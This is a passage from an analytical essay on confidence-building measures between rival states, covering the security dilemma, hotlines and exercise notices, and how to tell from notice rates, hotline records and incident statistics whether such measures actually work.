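Case work can also sometimes ease the security dilemma itself, which is worst when defensive preparations look like preparations for an attack. Country C flew its short-range drones too far from the border to reach it, which made the country more predictable without making it weaker. This works only where other countries can see the difference between the two kinds of preparation, so it is limited by Kahl's problem of telling systems apart.

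Xiao's recommendations also suggest that trust need not come before confidence-building measures. She recommends exchanges in less sensitive areas and wants the two governments to keep official channels open even during crises. These steps are close to confidence-building measures, so she presumably expects trust and such measures to grow together.

A harder objection to her diagnosis is that some fears are justified. The security dilemma explains how two states that want only to be safe can come to threaten each other. It does not apply in the same way if one of them intends to take territory, and reassuring the other state would then be dangerous. A case study cannot settle what a government wants, but it can identify a small concession that a peaceful state would lose very little by making. The neighbour could learn something from a refusal, though a government may also refuse out of habit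 or secrecy.

Sisson is less ambitious in her closing reply to her respondents, where she hopes her model will help well-intentioned people in both countries prepare a path "when the time is right".

### Signs that a measure works

Before adopting a measure, two governments should record current conditions, or they will not be able to tell whether it changed anything. They could then look for a few signs of change that they can observe without reading each other's code.

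| Sign | How it can mislead | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| A state sends notices of its exercises | It may announce the harmless ones and hide the rest | The share of exercises seen on radar for which it sent a notice |
| Duty officers answer calls | They may answer routine tests but not calls during a dispute | How long a useful reply takes when relations are tense |
| An incident does not escalate | Neither side may have wanted a fight anyway | Whether officers used the measure before they decided what to do |
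| There are fewer incidents | Patrols may have become rarer, or officers may have stopped reporting | Incidents per 100 encounters, using both sides' records |

Counting notices alone can make the measure seem to work better than it does. If Country C sends nine notices in a year but Country D's radar detects 12 flights large enough to require notice, Country C has announced only 75 per cent of them. The three unannounced flights deserve more attention than the others because they may reveal a clerical error in one military district or a deliberate attempt to hide something.

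Hotline calls need a similar check. A hotline that passes a test every week could still fail in a dispute, as the US–China one did after the balloon incident, so the governments should record test calls and real calls separately. The records should also show whether the facts in the first message turned out to be true, because a quick reply may not be a useful one.

Incident counts are the most tempting sign of whether an agreement is working and probably the easiest to misread, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose two navies have averaged four dangerous encounters a year, and they have two in the first year of an agreement. Even if the agreement made no difference, the chance of two or fewer encounters in a given year would be about 24 per cent. The chance of eight or fewer over four years, when 16 would be expected, would be only about 2 per cent. (Both figures assume that encounters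 occur independently and at a steady rate.) So it may take several years to learn whether the agreement helped, and by then both navies will have new vessels and software.

Reported incidents can rise while the sea becomes safer if captains start reporting near misses they previously kept quiet about. Comparing radar tracks with reports would help to distinguish a change in reporting from a change in conduct.

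Investigators can learn more from how officers handled a single incident than from a yearly total of incidents. When an uncrewed vessel has lost its control link, for example, they can check whether the two red lights came on and whether the frigate's captain knew what they meant. If he turned away before he noticed the lights, the signal played no part in avoiding a collision.

The governments should also go back to the people whose doubts led to the measure. If soldiers at a border post feared that an alert was a pretext for an incursion, researchers can ask them again after a year of advance calls. They should also check whether the soldiers still send out every available man after each call, since that would mean the calls have not reassured them.

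Greater trust is not always the right result. If Country D's radar shows that a notice was false, it should trust Country C less, and the measure has worked. Evaluators who surveyed only for rising trust would count this as a failure.

The two governments could review these records at a yearly meeting, as the American and Soviet navies did under the 1972 agreement. They should decide beforehand which results would make them change the measure. Otherwise each will be tempted to keep a notice or a hotline that no longer works, because ending it would look hostile.
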